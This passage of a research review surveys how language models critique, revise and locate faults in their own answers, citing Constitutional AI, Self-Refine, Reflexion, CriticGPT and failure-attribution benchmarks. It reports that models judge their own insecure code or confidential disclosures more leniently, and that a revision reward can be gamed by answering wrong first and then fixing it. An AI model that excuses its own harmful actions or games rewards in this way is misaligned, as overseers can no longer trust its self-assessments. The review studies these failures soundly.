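Bai and colleagues also tried skipping step 2 and asking for a revision directly. Critiques made smaller models' revisions less harmful but made almost no difference for larger models. The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, often wrote inaccurate or overstated critiques, yet its revisions were generally less harmful than the original answers. This is probably because the instruction in step 3 already specifies what kind of content to remove, so a model that recognises harm while it rewrites doesn't need an accurate critique. The researchers kept the critiques partly because they might make the model's reasoning more transparent.

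These results provide little evidence about whether revision keeps the good parts of an answer. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi and the model recommends an app. The revision declines to help and keeps nothing from the original answer, which is right because the whole answer was bad. Many of the requests were similar, because they were meant to provoke harmful answers.

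A second training stage used reinforcement learning. A model compared two answers to the same request and chose the less harmful one according to a principle. These choices were used to train a preference model, which supplied the reward. This stage again judged each answer as a whole.

### Self-Refine, Reflexion and RARR

*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) uses one model, without any training, to draft an answer, comment on it and revise it for up to four rounds. Examples in the prompt show the model how to write comments that name the phrases to change and suggest a specific fix. Every earlier draft and comment stays in the context so that the model can avoid repeating its mistakes, but the copying experiments in the previous section suggest that this may make it more likely to repeat them.

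Across seven tasks and three OpenAI models, the method raised scores by about 20 percentage points on average. GPT-4, used as a judge in place of humans, chose its refined dialogue replies over its first ones 74.6% of the time. On school mathematics, however, GPT-4's score rose only from 92.9% to 93.1%. Errors in mathematics can be hard to see, and ChatGPT's feedback on 94% of the mathematics answers was that everything looked good.

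Madaan and colleagues also varied how specific the comments were. When asked to reverse the sentiment of a review, ChatGPT scored 43.2 with specific comments, 31.2 with generic ones and 0 with none. For speeding up code, the scores were 27.5, 26.0 and 24.8, so specificity mattered much less.

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) keeps written lessons instead of accumulating drafts. To write a useful lesson, the model has to identify which action caused the failure, a problem the paper calls credit assignment. In one test, a text-based game of household tasks, an agent might act for many steps on the mistaken conclusion that it was holding an object. After a failed attempt, the model reads the record and writes a short note about what went wrong and what to do instead. The software then resets the game, and the next attempt starts with up to three recent notes in the model's context.

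With these notes, the agent completed 130 of 134 tasks over 12 retries. An agent that retried without notes stopped improving around the sixth or seventh attempt. On questions about Wikipedia articles, adding a reflection raised accuracy by eight points more than showing the model its latest attempt did. But in that test, the software decided whether to retry by comparing each answer with the correct one, which a deployed chatbot doesn't have.

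*RARR* (Gao, Dai and colleagues, 2022) uses evidence from outside the model to find and correct unsupported claims. A model first writes questions that cover the claims in a passage, and the system searches the web for evidence on each. In a separate prompt, the model judges whether the passage and the evidence imply the same answer. If they disagree, the model identifies the words that need changing and then produces a corrected passage. For example, one passage stated that the nose switches between nostrils every 45 minutes during sleep. The evidence gave about two hours, so the model replaced the number and left the other sentences unchanged.

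To measure how much of the original survives, Gao and colleagues count the single-character changes needed to turn the old text x into the new text y, written Lev(x, y):

$$\text{preservation} = \max\left(1 - \frac{\text{Lev}(x,y)}{\text{length}(x)},\ 0\right)$$

RARR scores how much of the original text a revision preserves. Changing ten characters in a 200-character passage gives 0.95, but the score becomes 0 unless people judge that the revision completely preserves the original intent. Without such a measure, a system could get a perfect score for evidence support by replacing the answer with a retrieved web page. RARR also rejects edits that change more than 50 characters or half the length of the original text. Searching for evidence would find a false claim in the debugging answer, but it wouldn't find the insult in "Only an idiot starts this counter at one", because no web page would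 contradict it for being insulting. To catch it, the critic needs a rule about how to treat users.

| Method | Who assigns blame | How precisely | What the model reads when it tries again | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional AI | The model, using a random principle | A free-text critique | The draft and its critique | Revisions, as training data |
| Self-Refine | The model | Often a phrase | All earlier drafts and comments | Nothing |
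| Reflexion | A test, rule or model gives the verdict, and the model explains it | Often one action | Up to three written lessons | Lessons for retrying the same task |
| RARR | A model that compares claims with search results | A few words | The current text and the evidence | A list of sources |

All four methods date from 2022 and 2023. OpenAI's more recent safe-completion reward for GPT-5 scores finished answers, so it is closer to Constitutional AI's second stage than to its critique-and-revision stage. Critique-and-revise loops are still common outside training, and *Asymmetric Capacity Allocation in Self-Refinement Pipelines* (2026) calls them a core mechanism in many agents.

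### Whether revision improves the answer

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI trained models at five levels of capability to summarise texts and to judge, critique and revise the summaries. The larger models' revisions were better than their first summaries, while smaller models gained little or nothing. Revising with a critique beat revising directly only when the model wrote several critiques and used the one it rated most helpful. Writing eight new summaries and choosing the best worked about as well for roughly the same computation. Choosing the best of several direct revisions may have worked better than either.

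Revising also puts correct answers at risk. If a is the share of answers that are right at first, f the fraction of wrong answers that a revision fixes and b the fraction of right answers that it breaks, the new share is

$$a' = a + (1-a)f - ab$$

Revision helps only if f/b is greater than a/(1 − a), where f is the rate at which the model fixes wrong answers, b is the rate at which it breaks right ones, and a is its accuracy before revision. For a model that is right 95.5% of the time, f must be more than 21 times b.

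Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, tested self-correction with and without outside help. The model answered, reviewed its answer and answered again, for up to two rounds. In one version, it relied only on its own review. In the other, software compared each answer with the correct one and stopped the revisions once the two matched, so revising could never turn a right answer into a wrong one. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

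| Model and test | First answer | After two rounds, no outside help | With the correct answer used to decide when to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5, common-sense questions | 75.8 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4, common-sense questions | 82.0 | 80.0 | 85.5 |

GPT-4's accuracy on 200 mathematics questions fell from 95.5% to 89.0% after it revised its answers, so it changed at least 13 of its 191 right answers to wrong ones. Three review prompts also lowered the scores of GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2 on both tests.

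The last column makes revision look better than it is, especially on the common-sense questions. Each question has five options, so guessing among the untried ones would fix half of the wrong answers in two rounds. GPT-3.5 fixed 57% of them, and GPT-4 fixed only 19%.

Huang and colleagues also found that one of Self-Refine's largest gains came partly from describing the task more fully during revision than in the first prompt. The task was to write a text containing up to 30 given concepts, and in the original work revision had raised the score from 44.0 to 67.0. With a clearer first prompt, the model scored 81.8 in a single call, and revising those answers lowered the score to 75.1.

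A fair test must also count the extra computation. Mirzaei (2026), in *Sample More, Reflect Less*, compared several methods with majority voting, in which the model solves a problem several times and the most common answer is chosen. In each comparison, voting used as many solutions as the other method's token count allowed. The tests used Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters and 150 questions from each of two mathematics sets. No method reliably beat voting. On competition problems, the largest model scored 66.7% with Self-Refine and 73.0% with voting at the same token count.

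Mirzaei also found that Self-Refine scored exactly the same as one plain attempt in five of the six combinations of model and test, although it used about five to six times as many tokens. A version of Reflexion that forced three retries never scored higher than a single attempt.

Voting only works when answers can match exactly, so it can't be used for a 20-sentence explanation. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested revision on open-ended requests and graded the answers against checklists. The models tested included seven instruction-tuned ones with downloadable weights. After revising their answers four times without outside feedback, all seven scored lower than their first drafts, by 0.3 to 9.9 points. Llama 4 Maverick lost the most, falling from 47.3 to 37.5. These models are well behind the best of late 2026, so the size of the losses may not carry over to stronger models.

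### Models as judges of their own answers

Self-correction seems plausible because people often find it easier to recognise a good answer than to write one. *SELF-[IN]CORRECT* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this holds for language models. A model wrote several answers to each question and then chose the one it judged best. The researchers compared the quality of its choices with that of answers picked at random from the same set. The tests covered mathematics, general knowledge, truthfulness and following instructions.

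In 54 of 56 tests, choosing among a model's candidate answers was not significantly better than picking one at random. Llama-2 7B's score on general-knowledge questions fell from 37.1% to 20.2% when it chose. But a non-significant result doesn't prove that judging is useless, and the base version of Llama-3 70B improved slightly on all four tasks, including from 77.7% to 78.8% in mathematics. Even a perfect judge can add little if the candidates are nearly all right or nearly all wrong.

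Mirzaei made a stricter comparison, between a model's choice from eight answers and a majority vote over the same eight. On competition problems, the 3-billion-parameter model scored 52.0% by choosing and 69.3% by voting. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 71.3% and 72.7%, which are too close to distinguish. Since the models didn't rewrite anything, the losses in the smaller models come entirely from poor judgement.

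Poor judgement can also stop the loop from running. Reflexion retries only if the critic rejects the answer. When Mirzaei used the 1.5-billion-parameter model as its own critic, it approved every answer in both sets, including the competition set, where more than half of its answers were wrong.

A model can sometimes detect a flaw that its critique doesn't mention. Saunders and colleagues had models choose between two summaries in two ways. One used the model's estimate of whether each summary contained a flaw, and the other used human grades of how severe the flaws in the model's written critiques were. The estimates led to better choices, and larger models did not close the gap. This suggests that the models picked up on problems they did not put into words. On addition problems, however, the critiques did better than the estimates.

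### Outside signals and training for revision

These results mostly concern models that had no outside feedback or special training in revising, both of which can help. In Self-Refine's mathematics test, gains rose to more than five points when an outside source indicated whether the current answer was wrong. RARR's search results and Reflexion's game environment also provide outside feedback.

Revising an answer using an outside signal, such as test results, improves only what that signal measures. *Autoreason* (SHL0MS and Hermes Agent, 2026) had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 revise programs after seeing the results of visible tests. The revised programs passed those tests on 81% of 150 programming problems, compared with 79% for a method that didn't revise. They passed hidden tests on 58% of the problems, compared with 59% without revision.

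The best-known training method is SCoRe, published by Kumar and colleagues in 2024. *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* (2026) describes how it works. The model answers a question, reads a message that "there might be an error in the solution above", whether or not there is one, and answers again. Each answer earns 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise, and a penalty keeps the model from changing too much from its starting point. Training has two stages, and *A Rolling Stone Gathers No Moss* (2025) explains that the second trains both answers together and shapes the reward to encourage real corrections.

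*Co-Evolving Policy and Reward for Code Generation* (2026) summarises two problems with simpler training that SCoRe was meant to address. If the training examples contain mistakes from another source, those mistakes may not match the model's own. A model can also learn to make only tiny edits, because a good first answer followed by a near copy still earns full marks.

A simple reward shows why encouraging corrections is delicate. Let r₁ and r₂ be the rewards for the first and second answers, and add a bonus, weighted by α, for improvement:

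$$R = r_1 + r_2 + \alpha(r_2 - r_1)$$

Without the bonus, fixing a wrong answer and changing a right answer to a wrong one both earn 1. The bonus raises the first reward to 1 + α and lowers the second to 1 − α. Two right answers earn 2, so if α is greater than 1, the model would earn the most by getting the first answer wrong and then fixing it. Something else, such as the penalty for drifting, then has to keep the first answer good.

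*MM-ReCoder* (2026), which trains models to write code that reproduces a chart, solves part of the credit-assignment problem in another way. In its first stage, the model writes several revisions of the same draft, so any difference in reward between them must come from the revising. A second stage trains the draft and the revision together. Combining the two stages worked better than using either alone.

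*Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) reviews this line of work and attributes success to feedback on outcomes, noting that reinforcement learning succeeded where supervised fine-tuning did not. Comparisons between the methods are less certain. *PAG* (2025) presents a later method in which the model also acts as its own verifier, but compares it with its own reimplementation of SCoRe because the official code is not public.

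Some newer methods also train on smaller units than a whole answer. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) describes S3C-MATH, which inserts wrong steps into correct solutions and trains the model to find and fix them while it writes. In *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine*, Han, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-8B to decide when to refine an unfinished answer. Even with its revisions, the model used 41.6% fewer tokens than ordinary generation, and its accuracy was 8.2% higher.

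Some evidence also favours critiques without such training. *Refining Over Resampling* (2026) compared refinement with and without a separate critique step, and the step helped in most settings. It raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-1.5B, the small model that did badly in Mirzaei's tests, from 55.6% to 58.0% on a set of 500 mathematics problems. On the harder 2025 AIME problems, the gain from 0% to 6.67% amounts to two problems out of 30. These gains don't contradict Mirzaei's results, because a critique can improve a revision even when another attempt would be a better use of the tokens.

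### Bad blame and bad rewriting

Much of the failure on reasoning tasks comes from models misjudging whether their answers are right. Revision made GPT-4's results in mathematics worse, but it improved them when the correct answer was used to decide when to stop. The model still had to do the rewriting in that case. ChatGPT approved wrong solutions in the Self-Refine tests, while the models Huang and colleagues tested abandoned right ones. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, also identifies feedback quality as the main bottleneck and adds that a model can't find an error by reviewing its own text if it lacks the relevant knowledge.

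Even with good feedback, a model can rewrite its answer badly. Vicuna-13B, a small open model, often failed to refine its answers even when Madaan and colleagues gave it correct feedback. Saunders and colleagues found that their small models were exceptionally bad at revising summaries from critiques when they were not allowed to keep the original.

In *Autoreason*, SHL0MS and Hermes Agent had Claude Haiku 3.5, a small Anthropic model, critique and revise its own work for 15 rounds on three writing tasks. Seven instances of Claude Sonnet 4 then ranked the results against those of other methods. Critique and revision averaged 16.3 out of 42 points, while the unrevised first drafts averaged 33.7. The model had deleted good material along with bad, and one policy document shrank from 331 words to 137. When Sonnet 4.6 revised a pitch with a 500-word limit, the text instead grew to 932 words and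 ranked last.

Part of this is also false blame, because a model asked to find problems will usually report some even if the draft is good, and then rewrite text that needed no change. *Autoreason* addresses this by making it an explicit option to leave the draft alone. In each round, new instances of the model, with no memory of earlier rounds, compare the current draft with a revision and with a mixture of the two. With Sonnet 4 as the judge, Haiku 3.5 got a perfect score of 42 using this method. In a separate comparison where Haiku 3.5 judged its own work, the method still scored 20.7 out of 28, against 18.3 for the first drafts and 8.0 for plain critique and revision. So even a weak judge can prevent much of the damage if it is allowed to reject a revision. The evidence is limited, though, because there were only three tasks and language models did all the grading.

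The same paper's programming results give weaker support to the claim that revision harms small models. Haiku 3.5 solved 35% of the problems with critique and revision and 38% with a "single pass", a difference of five problems. The paper's description of the set-up also defines "single pass" as the best of six independent attempts, which would make it a much stronger baseline than one draft. The newer Haiku 4.5 solved 61% with critique and revision and 60% with a single pass.

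In Constitutional AI, the largest model often misidentified what was wrong with an answer, but its revisions still removed the harm, though they made the answers somewhat less helpful. If the aim is only to make an answer harmless, an imprecise critique may be good enough. Keeping the 18 good sentences of the debugging answer requires more precision, and being told only that the answer is wrong may not provide it. When Huang and colleagues let GPT-3.5 retry only its wrong mathematics answers, it fixed about 35% of them. For the rest, the scores don't show whether the model failed to find the mistake or found it and couldn't correct it.

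## Asking a model to point to the faulty part

Rewriting a whole answer can spoil its good sentences. If a critic model marks exactly which words are wrong, the system can leave the rest alone. The simplest way to locate the fault is to show the critic the answer and ask it to quote the faulty passage or give the passage's number.

### Comments attached to quotations

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a model that OpenAI trained to review code. CriticGPT reads a question and an answer, then quotes passages from the answer and comments on what is wrong with each. Its critiques contained four quotations on average. In one example, it quoted the line of a program that checks whether a file is inside a permitted folder, and explained that a user could get past the check by giving another folder a similar name.

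For most of the training data, contractors inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's programs and described each one. They then ranked several critiques of the altered program, and a reward model learned from the rankings. Having a described bug to check for made the contractors more consistent. They agreed much more often on whether a critique had caught that bug than on whether it was comprehensive or contained trivial complaints.

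Software can easily check that a quotation is real by searching the answer for the quoted words, and it rejects the comment if they don't appear. If the words appear twice, the critic also has to give their position. But a quotation of any of the 18 good sentences in the debugging answer would pass this check, because it only confirms that the sentence exists. Deciding whether the sentence is at fault still requires judgement or a test.

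CriticGPT's judgement was often wrong. It caught more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers did, but it also invented problems and raised trivial ones much more often. McAleese and colleagues could adjust this balance with a search procedure that forces the critic to start new quotations, samples several critiques and picks the one with the highest total:

$$\text{total} = \text{reward model's score} + \lambda \cdot \text{number of quotations}$$

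A larger λ favours longer critiques, which catch more bugs but also contain more false blame. The researchers didn't know which setting would be best for training. For a retry system, missed faults were much more serious than false blame in the earlier calculation. This favours a larger λ, as long as rewriting a good sentence rarely damages it.

A version of CriticGPT also checked ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called flawless, most of which didn't involve code. When the critic reported a problem, a second rater who saw the critique substantially lowered the answer's rating in 24% of cases. Without a critique, second raters gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of answers first rated flawless. The critic therefore found real problems that people had missed, but second raters judged about three quarters of its reports to be minor or unfounded.

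### Finding an error and fixing it

Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, tested error finding and error correction separately. They built BIG-Bench Mistake, a set of 2,186 step-by-step solutions that Google's PaLM 2 wrote for five kinds of puzzle: sorting words, tracking shuffled objects, logical deduction, arithmetic and closing brackets in the right order. For the first four, at least three people read each solution to find the first wrong step. These readers had no special expertise but agreed almost perfectly, with agreement scores of 0.98 or above. A program did most of the labelling for the bracket puzzles.

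Five models had to give the number of the first wrong step or report that there was none. GPT-4 did best, answering 52.9% correctly when it judged each step separately and 39.8% when it read the whole solution and gave one position. GPT-3.5-Turbo answered only 14.8% correctly when it judged each step separately.

Judging every step also caused more false alarms, because each judgement is another chance to find a fault in a correct solution. If a critic wrongly flags 5% of good sentences, it will flag at least one sentence in 64% of 20-sentence answers that have no faults.

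To test error correction, the researchers supplied the true location of the first error, and the software deleted the step containing it and everything after. PaLM 2 then sampled a new version of the step, trying up to eight times to get one that differed from the original, and completed the solution. For comparison, the researchers ran the same procedure from a random location. The table gives the percentage of wrong answers that became right and of right answers that became wrong.

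| Puzzle | Fixed, true location | Fixed, random location | Broken, true location | Broken, random location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word sorting | 23.5 | 11.8 | 11.1 | 15.6 |
| Shuffled objects | 43.9 | 20.4 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| Logical deduction | 36.9 | 21.6 | 11.4 | 13.3 |
| Arithmetic | 18.0 | 10.6 | 0.0 | 8.9 |
| Brackets | 18.1 | 5.2 | 6.8 | 15.9 |

PaLM 2 fixed between 1.7 and 3.5 times as many wrong answers when it was given the true location of the error as when it was given a random one. It could therefore produce many correct solutions it had missed, once something else found the error. Tyen and colleagues concluded that finding mistakes was the main bottleneck in self-correction.

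The phrase "can correct them" is generous, though. Even when given the true location of the mistake, PaLM 2 fixed fewer than half of the wrong answers for every kind of puzzle. The software had also deleted the mistake, so it was not in the model's input. This avoids the copying problem described earlier, but it tests whether a model can continue from a correct prefix, which is easier than repairing a sentence and keeping the text after it.

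By the earlier formula for revisions, revising at the rates measured for shuffled objects raises accuracy only if fewer than about 87% of the original answers are right. That threshold is rough because the 6.7% of right answers that revision broke were only three out of 45. Tyen and colleagues also simulated less accurate locators and found that, for most puzzles, the gains exceeded the losses once the locator was right about 60% to 70% of the time, an accuracy GPT-4 did not reach in 2023.

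Finding the fault may no longer be the bottleneck for coding agents. *From Finding to Fixing* (2026) compared agents' repair rates with and without fault locations from separate tools. On SWE-bench Verified, correct locations changed the repair rate of GPT-5.6 Luna, a recent OpenAI model, by less than one percentage point, probably because the agent can find most of these bugs by itself. When the tools missed the right location entirely, the rate fell by 5 to 12 points, probably because the wrong locations misled the agent.

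### Recovering without being asked

Models sometimes notice an error while they are still writing. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) had models write the first 100 tokens of a solution. Another model then inserted an error, for example by moving a decimal point, and the original model continued from the altered text as if it had written it, without being asked to check anything.

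DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 still solved 89.3% of school mathematics problems with the inserted error and 96.4% without it. Llama 3.3 70B, which has no special training in long reasoning, fell from 96.4% to 43.1%, and the small Command R7B fell from 88.0% to 10.8%. QwQ-32B, another reasoning model, solved 66.4% when it had written the altered opening itself and 24.0% when a different model had. Its ability to recover seems to depend partly on the style of the text it is continuing.

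Silver and colleagues warn that the inserted errors may have been unusually easy to notice. Some contradicted a number in the problem. This kind of recovery also leaves the mistake in the answer, which is acceptable for an arithmetic error but not for an insult.

### Letting the critic see the right answer

A critic might fail to find an error because it can't solve the problem. Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025) tested this in *LLMs cannot spot math errors* by giving models the reference solution. In a third condition, the model first used the reference to correct the student's solution, keeping the student's method and changing as little as possible. It then looked for the first error in the student's original solution, with the corrected version in its context. The table gives the percentage of first errors that the models located exactly.

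| Model | School problems: no help | Reference | Corrected version | Harder problems: no help | Reference | Corrected version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 42.5 | 49.5 | 61.3 | 19.6 | 24.1 | 33.0 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 49.9 | 62.4 | 64.8 | 24.1 | 39.5 | 47.9 |
| GPT-4o | 54.5 | 63.6 | 64.6 | 39.3 | 43.7 | 49.4 |
| LearnLM-1.5-Pro | 54.9 | 64.1 | 63.7 | 42.5 | 49.7 | 51.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Math | 45.0 | 30.4 | 19.1 | 21.9 | 28.5 | 21.5 |

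Even when given a reference solution, the best models wrongly located more than a third of the errors in school problems and half of those in harder ones. A reference solution may take three steps where the student took six, and use different variables, so the model has trouble matching the two solutions. The corrected version follows the student's steps, so the first real difference is likely to be the error.

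A model's ability to solve a problem barely predicted its ability to find the error. Qwen2.5-72B-Math, which is trained to solve math problems, did worst. When it wrote corrected versions, it often kept the student's mistake and added false steps later to reach the known answer.

This suggests another way to find the fault in the debugging answer. A model could write a polite version with as few changes as possible, and ordinary software could list the sentences that differ. Every unnecessary change would count as a fault, so the model must be able to leave good sentences alone. Many of the models in the previous section couldn't do that. Srivatsa and colleagues also supplied a correct solution, but a chatbot has no equivalent for most requests.

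### Better scores in mathematics

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProcessBench*, made a larger and harder test with 3,400 solutions to problems ranging from school arithmetic to mathematical olympiads. A model must name the earliest wrong step or report that every step is correct. If E is its accuracy on solutions with an error and C its accuracy on solutions without one, its score is their harmonic mean:

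$$F_1 = \frac{2EC}{E+C}$$

A critic that approves everything or finds fault with everything scores 0. In December 2024, GPT-4o averaged 61.9, while o1-mini, an early OpenAI model trained to reason at length, averaged 87.9. The 2023 result for GPT-4 is therefore a poor guide to what models can do now.

Even experts found the labelling difficult. Three people with doctoral-level training in mathematics labelled each solution, and up to two more joined if the three disagreed. The researchers discarded about 30% of the solutions, nearly all because no three of the five labellers agreed. The remaining cases are the clearer ones, so a critic would probably score lower on an unfiltered set.

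Among solutions with a correct final answer, the share containing a wrong step ranged from 3.5% for school problems to 51.8% for the hardest set. Judging such a solution correct as a whole overlooks the wrong step.

In this test, the model only has to find the earliest error, because people can reasonably disagree about whether later steps are wrong. For example, step 3 might give x = 2 instead of 3, and step 4 might then correctly double it to 4. *PRMBench* (2025) is more detailed, with 83,456 labelled steps and several types of error. According to *GPRM* (2026), *PRMBench* requires models to find every wrong step, not just the first.

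Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* that an error can also become visible long after the step that caused it. Suppose step 2 of a solution misreads a price. The step looks reasonable by itself, and nothing seems wrong until step 5, where a customer receives more change than they paid. Their method checks whether each step follows from the text before it and whether it supports the next one. It then tries repairing a few candidate steps to see which repair removes the inconsistency.

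With DeepSeek-V3.2, this method located 80.7% of the errors in ProcessBench's school math problems and approved 95.3% of the correct solutions, for a score of 87.4. The much older o1-mini had scored 93.2 on the same problems. On medical reasoning with deliberately inserted errors, the method located only 42.2% of the errors and approved 48.9% of the correct solutions. A wrong medical statement can sound plausible by itself, so high scores in mathematics may not carry over to other subjects.

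### Agents that fail after many steps

Locating an error is harder in the records of AI agents, which call tools, read the results and often hand work to one another. The best-known test is Who&When, from 2025, with 126 fairly short transcripts of failed runs and 58 longer ones. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, give its definition of the step to find:

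$$i^* = \min\{\, i : \text{correcting step } i \text{ and continuing from there makes the run succeed} \,\}$$

Their own method uses GPT-4o to trace how information passed between steps, select up to four candidate steps, and judge whether repairing each one would have made the run succeed, without rerunning the agents. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, simply prompted newer models to name the step. The table gives the percentage of steps located exactly.

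| Locator | Short transcripts | Long transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 19.1 | 4.2 |
| Early prompting method, whole transcript at once | 15.9 | 5.2 |
| Liao and colleagues' method with GPT-4o | 50.0 | 32.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, prompted | 52.4 | 35.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, prompted | 46.0 | 39.3 |
| Claude Opus 5, prompted | 50.8 | 35.7 |

The early prompting method did no better than guessing on short transcripts. By October 2026, prompting a recent model worked about as well as an elaborate method built on an older model, though the comparison is rough. The percentages for the prompted models are consistent with a sample of only 63 short and 28 long transcripts, in which case each long transcript changes the score by about 3.6 percentage points. None of these tests included the strongest models of late 2026.

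Models also often miss the faulty step in other agent tests. In *CatchBench* (2026), the best judge, GPT-5.5, ranked the faulty step first 45.2% of the time. In *AgentProcessBench* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash labelled 81.6% of individual steps correctly but found the first error in only 65.8% of cases. These scores mean little without a baseline. In *OpenDiscoveryTrace* (2026), 68.1% of first errors occurred at the first step, so a program that always picks that step would score higher there than either model did on its own test.

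Part of the difficulty is missing information. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined the Who&When transcripts, which record what each agent wrote but not what it read. They judged that in at least 21% of cases, developers couldn't reliably identify the faulty step from these outputs. On their own set of 220 failures, recording the inputs and the agents' set-up raised one locator's accuracy from 17% to 30%, and letting it also rerun parts of the task raised its accuracy to 33%. A critic for a chat answer should therefore see the instructions and the request as well as the answer, because the word "idiot" is not a fault if the user asked for a comedy roast.

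Which step counts as faulty also depends on the convention used. Suppose one agent invents a fact and a second agent, assigned to check facts, lets it through. Chen and colleagues blame the second agent, because the run was still recoverable until the check failed. Under the Who&When definition, the first agent is at fault if correcting its step would have saved the run. Even with Chen and colleagues' convention written down, the annotators' initial agreement on the faulty step was only 0.64.

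Models may also contain information about errors that doesn't appear in their answers. Wendy Zheng and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of small open models. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, the classifier found the faulty step in 47.6% of short transcripts, while the model's own answers were right at most 14.3% of the time. They describe this as a gap between the model's internal information and its output. But only the classifier was trained on labelled transcripts, so some of the difference may come from patterns in the data, such as where errors usually occur.

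### When the critic wrote the answer

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, tested whether models judge an action more leniently when they appear to have produced it. They used ten models and compared three arrangements:

- In a fresh context, the user's message contains the action and asks the model to rate it.
- In the previous-turn arrangement, the action appears as the model's own earlier reply, and the user then asks for a rating.
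- In the same-turn arrangement, the model produces the action and rates it in one reply.

The actions included ordinary code changes, code with security holes and forwarding confidential documents. For ordinary code, the researchers ran tests to see which changes worked, then measured how well the ratings separated working changes from failing ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The ratings scored 0.99 in a fresh context, 0.92 for the previous turn and 0.89 for the same turn. The chance of ranking a failing change above a working one therefore rose from about 1% to 8% and 11%. The scores fell mostly because failing code received higher ratings.

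Models were also more lenient about harm. In one setting, they were five times as likely to approve an insecure code change when it appeared to be their own. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of disclosing a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh context, but 0 after it had apparently disclosed the document itself. Shifts in the other direction were five to ten times rarer.

Telling a model that it had written the code made little difference, usually less than half a point out of 10. The effect came from the position of the action in the conversation, and it was usually strongest when the model had produced the action itself. In the code test, ratings of another model's work were equally accurate in all three arrangements, so a developer who tests a critic only on stored examples from other models could miss the problem. Giving the critic more room to reason didn't consistently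 reduce the effect.

The same model can act as a separate critic. Giving it a fresh context, with the answer pasted into the user's message, avoids most of the bias, but the system must process the text again instead of reusing computation from the writing stage. A different model might catch errors that the writer can't recognise, but this experiment doesn't test that. The ratings were of whole actions, so the effect on locating faults is a guess. A critic that finds nothing wrong with an answer will have no faulty sentence to quote, and developers who use a model's own diagnoses as training data would have the same problem.

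### From wrong steps to harmful sentences

Khullar and colleagues measured judgements of harm directly, but the location scores in this section all come from reasoning, code and agent tasks. These scores may not predict how well a critic can find the harmful part of an answer.

Looking for the first error makes sense in mathematics because later steps inherit it, but harmful sentences often don't depend on each other. If sentences 8 and 15 of the debugging answer contained two separate insults, correcting only one would still leave an unacceptable answer, so with the rest of the text fixed, no single correction would be decisive in the Who&When sense. In the actual example, sentence 15 depends on sentence 8, so making sentence 8 polite would repair both. A critic for harmful text has to return every faulty segment, and its accuracy on first errors is a poor guide to how many of the others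 it would find.

Some harm has no clear location. In o3's answer about pyrotechnics, for example, the electrical figures are spread over many lines. Similarly, McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't study code bugs spread across many lines.

People also agree less about harm than about errors. Annotators agreed almost perfectly on the first error in BIG-Bench Mistake, while agreement on which characters in online comments were toxic was 0.65 at best, though the measures differ and the numbers aren't strictly comparable. Low agreement matters because a critic can't be much more accurate than the labels used to score it. If researchers discarded disputed cases, as Zheng and colleagues did for ProcessBench, a harm benchmark would lose many of the cases that matter most. More specific questions may help. McAleese and colleagues' raters agreed more about a named bug than about a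 critique's general quality, so "Which sentences insult the user?" will probably get more consistent answers than "What is wrong with this answer?"

Open insults may well be easier to locate than mathematical errors. A critic can see what is wrong with sentence 8 without calculating anything. In 2022, Anthropic's models removed most of the harm from their answers even when their critiques were inaccurate. Sentence 15 is more like the misread price, because it looks harmless until the critic connects it to another part of the text. Current critics will probably find sentence 8 nearly every time and miss sentence 15 more often, but none of these experiments measured this.

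## Testing blame by removing or resampling a part

A critic that reads the debugging answer has to judge whether sentence 15 is at fault. A system can instead test this by changing the sentence and checking whether the outcome changes. A segment's blame is then how much worse the outcome is with it than without it. There are several ways to remove a segment, and they can give the same segment very different scores.

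### Three formulas for blame

The simplest test is deletion. Let H be a judge's harm score between 0 and 1, y the answer and sᵢ its i-th sentence. The blame for sentence i is the fall in harm when a program deletes it:

$$B_{\text{deletion}}(i) = H(y) - H(y \text{ without } s_i)$$

Deletion requires no new text and only one more judgement for each sentence tested, but the shortened answer may make no sense. Without sentence 8, for example, sentence 15 refers to the wrong sentence, so the judge scores a text that nobody would have written. Developers can run a similar test inside a safety classifier by masking tokens of its input.

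Resampling avoids this. The model keeps the text before sentence i, writes a different sentence in its place and completes the answer. Many such rollouts give the rate of bad outcomes without the sentence, and rollouts that start just after sentence i give the rate with it:

$$B_{\text{resampling}}(i) = P(\text{bad} \mid s_1 \dots s_i) - P(\text{bad} \mid s_1 \dots s_{i-1}, \text{a different sentence})$$

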